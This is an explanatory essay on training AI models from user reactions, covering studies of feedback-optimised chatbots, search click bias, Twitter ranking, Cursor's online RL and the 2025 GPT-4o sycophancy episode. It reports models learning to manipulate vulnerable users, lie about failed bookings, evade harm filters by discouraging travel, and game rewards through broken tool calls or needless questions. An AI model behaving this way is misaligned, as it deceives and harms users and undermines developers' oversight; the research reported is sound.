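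Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and suggests that models could also learn from what users do later. A returned item or a cancelled booking may reveal a failure that the customer missed at first, although the model would only learn from it after a delay.

### Learning to manipulate users for approval

Kongsilp's agents received thanks despite failing by accident, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to get approval by harmful means. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked to simulated users, another language model rated the conversations from the user's point of view, and the researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations with Kahneman-Tversky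 Optimization. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

They built four settings in which users' approval was a poor guide to their interests.

| Setting | Why approval was misleading | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To report success, or talk them out of the trip |
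| Advice on trying something harmful | Users who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated later replies highly | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Probably not everyone in therapy would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then varied how many users did. They called these users "gameable", and gave most of them a background suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice and had backgrounds suggesting independence. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. It learned to do this even without being told that these users were gullible.

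The training method helps explain how so few users could matter. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), each round collected 160 conversations and trained on only the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest. Since 2% of 160 is about three conversations, those users could supply three of the ten good examples if they were all delighted.

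Williams and colleagues point out that annotators are harder to exploit in this way. They can be fooled too, but the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. A conversation with a user contains clues about what that user will reward.

### Attempts to prevent it

One attempted remedy was to mix in ordinary safety data, including the comparisons Anthropic bought from crowdworkers for Bai and colleagues' project. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was under control.

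Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination, which was harder for the filter to detect.

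Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training on user feedback. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. General test questions don't contain the signs of vulnerability that triggered the behaviour, so a developer would need to examine conversations with the kinds of users that appeared in training.

### A follow-up with eleven models

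The original experiments used models from 2024, mainly one with 8 billion parameters. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the settings with 11 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and made half the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users than the others.

Harmful targeting appeared again. Larger models targeted vulnerable users less in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

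The therapy and advice settings were similar enough to compare step by step. The therapy prompt gave the model a therapist's role and described vulnerable users as vulnerable. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from a user's writing that they wanted validation. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting to match therapy in these respects, smaller models' advantage disappeared and then began to reverse. Larger models seem better at both heeding an explicit warning about a user and exploiting a hint.

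The training method differed too. For each message, Eshuijs and colleagues' models wrote five answers and learned from the differences in their ratings. A safety-trained model rarely writes a very harmful answer, so this method can rarely reward one. Selecting the extremes from 160 conversations makes a single rare answer more likely to enter the training data. In the therapy setting, two larger models without safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models, which suggests that the protection came from safety training rather than size.

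But a 4-billion-parameter model that showed no harmful targeting for the first half of training later showed more of it than the two smallest models in its family. The follow-up makes it less likely that the 2024 result was specific to one model or algorithm, but like the 2024 study, it used simulated feedback, and it tested no model near the size of today's leading ones.

### How simulated users differ from people

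In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. People were curt, revealed details gradually and sometimes lost their temper. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and almost none were short. The customer-service agent succeeded 64% of the time with people and up to 78% with simulators.

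The gap between simulated and real users is wider for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were also further from those of the Black speakers. A developer who tested only with simulators could miss that the product worked worse for some customers.

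Simulated users are also easier to please in ordinary chats. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave seven simulators tasks taken from 1,000 real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The simulators gave much more positive feedback than the real users had. To match the real distribution, between 25% and 45% of the feedback labels would have to change for models that had only been told to act as users, compared with 7% for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. But UserLM had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, and in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks it resembled people less closely than many general-purpose models did.

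Better imitation may also lead to better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared assistants while working on writing tasks. They preferred an assistant trained with the simulator SFTUser to the original, but training with another simulator, RPUser1, made little difference.

### Which findings this weakens

The rate of collapse in Kongsilp's shop is probably a poor guide to real products. If real customers are less polite about failures than Gemini, a reader will mistake fewer failures for successes. Collapse could still happen, since one mistaken lesson on the first night was sometimes enough to cause it. The shortage of clear approval could be worse with real users. Kongsilp's lifelike user praised or accepted a perfect purchase 60% of the time, whereas real users in WildChat rarely gave praise. SDPO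 would probably also need more conversations to adapt to a real person than to the cooperative simulated users in its tests.

The finding about users thanking the agent for failed tasks holds up better. When the database check in Zhou and colleagues' study recorded a failure, people still considered the task successful 70.6% of the time. Some of them may have been right, because the check can reject a valid alternative solution. The study's agent was also more capable: it was GPT-5.2, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot than those of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Even so, real people often approve of results that the check counts as failures, so Gemini's politeness can't be the whole explanation.

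None of these comparisons included people as vulnerable as the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The researchers decided how those users would react, so the results show what a model may learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues considered the advice setting unrealistic, and real travellers would eventually discover that they had no ticket. The researchers didn't test real users because of the cost and ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Evidence about sycophancy towards real users has come mainly from released products.

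## Deployed systems trained on their users' reactions

Search engines and recommender systems learned from their users long before chatbots existed. They rely mainly on clicks, which take almost no effort to collect and come from the people who wanted the results. But people can only click on what a system shows them, and they click more on results near the top of the page. A search engine that treated every click as equal evidence of preference would keep promoting the results it already ranked first.

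### Clicks and position

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. To test whether the first result was simply better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and had judges rank the results by how promising they looked. When the judges preferred the result shown first, students clicked only the first in 15 cases and only the second in 1. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first in 10 cases and only the second in 7. These numbers are small, but they suggest that students partly trusted Google's order over their own reading.

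Clicks also depend on the other results on the page. When the researchers reversed the order of Google's results, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant. Joachims and colleagues therefore suggest treating a click as a comparison with the other results the user noticed. If someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, they probably preferred it to both. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81% of the time, while the judges matched one another 90% of the time.

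Unfortunately, this rule can only ever favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on such preferences tends to turn its own ranking upside down. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, instead give each click a weight:

weight of a click = 1 / P(the user looked at that position)

Suppose users always look at the first result but look at the tenth only 10% of the time. A click on the tenth result then counts as ten clicks, because for every user who saw it and clicked, about nine others would have clicked if they had looked. The same problem arose with the person in the corridor, who might have been looking at their phone, but a search engine can measure attention by experiment.

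A search engine can measure how position affects clicks by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen lower one in some searches. Suppose people click on top results 40% of the time when they stay at the top, and 10% of the time when the engine moves them to fifth place. The results are equally good on average, so the drop must come from the position. Fifth place gets a quarter of the attention that the top does, so clicks there should count four times as much.

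Joachims and colleagues tested click weighting on a live search engine for scientific articles. They randomly swapped results for a week to measure attention, and trained one ranking on three weeks of weighted clicks and another on the same clicks without weights. In a direct test, users favoured the weighted ranking in 95 searches and the unweighted one in 60, with 102 ties. The weighted ranking also beat the site's existing hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

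In simulations, extra clicks barely improved the unweighted method because they repeated the same bias. This suggests that a huge volume of user reactions may not make up for their poor quality. However, the unweighted method did better than the weighted one when data was scarce, because a few heavily weighted clicks could then dominate the weighted method's training.

Randomly swapping results makes some searches worse, so a company may prefer to avoid it. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) estimated position bias from eBay's search logs without such swaps. In offline tests, the rankings trained with this correction clearly beat a ranking without it.

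The direct tests in the scientific search engine used interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result. In a common version, each round adds the top remaining result from each ranking, in random order so that neither ranking always gets the better positions. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes using interleaving to compare five recommender systems on an academic search site.

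The usual alternative to interleaving is an A/B test, which shows different versions to separate groups of users. Interleaving needs far less data because each user compares both versions at once. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests across ten experiments. However, its results can be misleading. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in 82% of 29 cases. In one case involving a ranking optimised for the whole set of results, interleaving showed clear harm while the A/B test showed no change in conversions. Mixing two lists presumably breaks up results chosen to work well together.

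Chatbots that show two answers side by side can borrow these methods, for instance by randomising which answer appears on the left. But in most conversations the chatbot gives one answer at a time, so a developer can't use randomised placement to find out whether a silent user read the third paragraph.

### What people react to and what they say they want

Correcting for an item's position shows what people would click on if they looked at everything, but not whether they would be glad to have clicked. Some social media users behave like the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, who keeps eating crisps while hoping someone will take the bowl away.

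*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each user. The researchers mixed these with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

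The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
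| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But users valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and they valued its political tweets less. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the problem with political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has its own drawback, at least when there are only about twenty tweets to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single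 moment.

Some reactions reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values X's ranking promoted tended to conflict with their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

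Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly matched them at all (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), probably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the ranking could learn to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on personal reactions came from only 149 people.

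Ranking by engagement can also change what people want. In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. According to Nature Asia (2026), people assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on users' views or on whom they followed. So the accounts a user follows may partly reflect what an earlier ranking showed them, even though following an account looks like a deliberate choice.

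### Accepting and rejecting code suggestions

A programmer who accepts a code suggestion gives a clearer signal than someone who lingers on a tweet, because the code goes straight into their work. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a feature called Tab predicts the user's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and the user presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions, using data from a service that handles over 400 million requests a day.

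Bad suggestions interrupt people, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer is about to do. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one in 2022 that scored the situation on 11 features and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to stay silent, with rewards like these:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
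- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns this on average:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 30% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.05, so the model should show the suggestion. At 20%, it is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the model should show nothing. The model only has to learn which situations tend to earn a positive reward, so it doesn't need to be given the chance of acceptance.

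The 25% threshold follows from the company's decision to let one accepted suggestion offset three rejected ones, not from user data. A programmer who hates interruptions might weigh the two equally, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The actual reward is more complicated, since it also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes the model's choices partly random, then makes those that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. The method requires on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. At the time of the account, releasing a version and collecting its data took one and a half to two hours. Models trained on WildChat learned instead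 from users' reactions to other models, collected months or years earlier.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, 1,000 suggestions would have led to 250 acceptances and 750 rejections. In the same situations, the new model would have made 790 suggestions, with about 253 acceptances and 537 rejections.

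Jackson and colleagues don't give the acceptance rates, or say how much of the change came from this training rather than other differences between the two models. Acceptance also shows only that the code looked right to the user at the time. Still, Tab is close to an ideal case for learning from users, because its suggestions are short enough to check, users react within seconds, and their reactions don't need a judge model to interpret them.

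Few developers have enough users to copy this. The group behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, built a similar system for an open-source editor, described in *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025). Their plugin recorded a rejection if the user didn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user had only stepped away. But the group lacked enough users to train on, so they had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 score the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model more than 20 times its size. Since DeepSeek also graded the test, the result shows that the training system works but not that users would have preferred the suggestions.

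### An agent with a new version every five hours

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that it is much easier to simulate the computer an agent works on than the person directing it. They therefore train on real users in a cycle:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
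2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The company updates the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions of Composer in a day. Speed matters because the rewards are noisy even when they come from the current model, and older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

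In an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, as one would expect from a product that already works. Without the number of users or a margin of error, an outsider can't tell how reliable they are. The first two measures also resemble what Cursor would likely reward in training, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check, such as counting the bugs users found a month later.

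Cursor's Composer model has to call tools, for example to read a file, and sometimes produces a call that doesn't work. Cursor originally left examples with broken calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to produce broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

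The other case was harder to recognise as cheating. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is sometimes the right response, so the behaviour looked reasonable in any single conversation. But a flaw in the reward meant that asking more questions never became a disadvantage, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

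Both problems arose because the agent could avoid a penalty by doing nothing. In Tab, the zero reward is meant to allow this, because the user hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so the reward should also have penalized unnecessary questions.

Jackson and colleagues claim that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted trick becomes in effect a "bug report". The claim has some merit, because a programmer soon notices an agent that keeps asking questions instead of writing code, and the company can see the effect in its figures within days.

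However, people had to notice the problem in a separate statistic and rewrite the rule, because the users' reactions went into a reward that was encouraging the questions. The claim also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in doubt. Both published tricks left work visibly undone. If Composer instead learned to write code that ran well but had a security hole, users might keep it without complaining, and every measure in the A/B test could improve. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of failure whenever people can't see the whole result.

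Cursor is also reporting on its own product, and only Cursor knows how many tricks it found or how long they lasted. The two failures it published are believable because they are embarrassing, but they are little evidence about any others it may have missed.

Composer's users mostly react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer jobs, users will instead return every few hours and judge a finished result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It will also be harder to trace to a particular decision, since a user who rejects three hours of work may be objecting to a mistake in the first ten minutes.

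### Thumbs-up data and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

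OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation of how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

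OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the two signals score two possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

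When the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, training favours the honest answer. Once the weight passes about 36%, training favours the answer that gives praise, although each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. A developer who tested the thumbs signal at a low weight would see only its benefits, such as detecting answers that had clearly gone wrong.

OpenAI had already made some use of thumbs ratings in training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first account of the episode, describes them as one of the ways it teaches its models to follow its principles, and says this update relied too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

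OpenAI might still have caught the problem before release. Its offline tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. An A/B test with a small number of users also went well, but it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which were much the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should be expected to earn them in a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test results and released the model.

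This is good evidence that user approval can push a widely used model towards flattery, as it did with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report training the same update without that data. Paid annotators can be flattered too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators, which could apply to users or paid annotators. But an annotator has less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's business plan than the person who wrote the plan does.

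OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data. It said that it would change how it collects and uses feedback so as to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, though it didn't explain how it would measure that. It also made several commitments about releases:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
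- Expert testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.

Most of these changes add deliberate judgement by staff or volunteers to ordinary users' reactions. They take money and time, which reduces the saving that made user feedback attractive.

### Consent, privacy and unpaid work

Annotators are paid and know that they are producing training data, but a person who rejects a code suggestion may not know that the rejection trains a model, or which version of the model they are using. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed that ChatGPT had become strangely enthusiastic had no announcement to consult. OpenAI has since said that it will announce even subtle updates.

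Academic researchers work under stricter rules. Milli's and Epstein's teams got informed consent from everyone whose feed they collected, and an ethics board approved each study. In its two accounts, Cursor describes the training in some detail but doesn't explain what users agree to or whether they can refuse. OpenAI doesn't say whose ratings it used in either of its two accounts of the sycophancy episode. Terms on training can differ between providers and between consumer and business accounts, so people have to check the current terms and settings for their own account.

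An opt-out may come too late to keep a user's conversations from affecting the model. If a company updates its model every five hours, a conversation from the morning may have changed the weights before the user finds the right setting in the evening. Deleting the conversation doesn't undo that change, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. Asking users first is easier, and RLinf's developers suggest starting this kind of training with users who have opted in to experiments.

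Consent is also complicated when the data involves someone else. A programmer's code often belongs to an employer, and a person asking for advice about a marriage is describing a spouse who has not agreed to share anything. Thumbs ratings reveal little on their own, but developers need the conversation to interpret them. Users have a harder time noticing or refusing the collection of less obvious signals, such as the mouse movements that Chang and colleagues recorded.

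If many users opt out of having their conversations used for training, the model learns from those who remain. Lawyers and doctors have good reasons to keep their conversations private, and a company whose business customers opt out would learn mainly from consumers. It would then lack the complaints it most needs from specialists, and might have to pay them for their judgements at the rates recruiters advertise.

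When a company stops paying for labelling, its users do the work instead. Suppose one in ten of Tab's 400 million daily requests produced a suggestion that the user spent half a second rejecting. Users would spend about 5,600 hours a day on these rejections, worth $167,000 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for generalist annotators. In five days, they would exceed the 25,000 hours budgeted for labelling 100,000 comparisons.

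Training doesn't account for most of the time users spend rejecting suggestions, since they would also reject suggestions from a model that never learned, and probably more of them. Users also get a better tool in return. Training burdens them only when it exposes them to something they would otherwise have avoided, such as a suggestion shown partly at random to see what happens, a good search result moved down the page, or an afternoon with a version of Composer that asked too many questions. For most people these are small annoyances. The harm was greater for anyone who took GPT-4o's encouragement seriously during those few days in April, and they had no way of knowing that other users' thumbs-ups had helped produce it.
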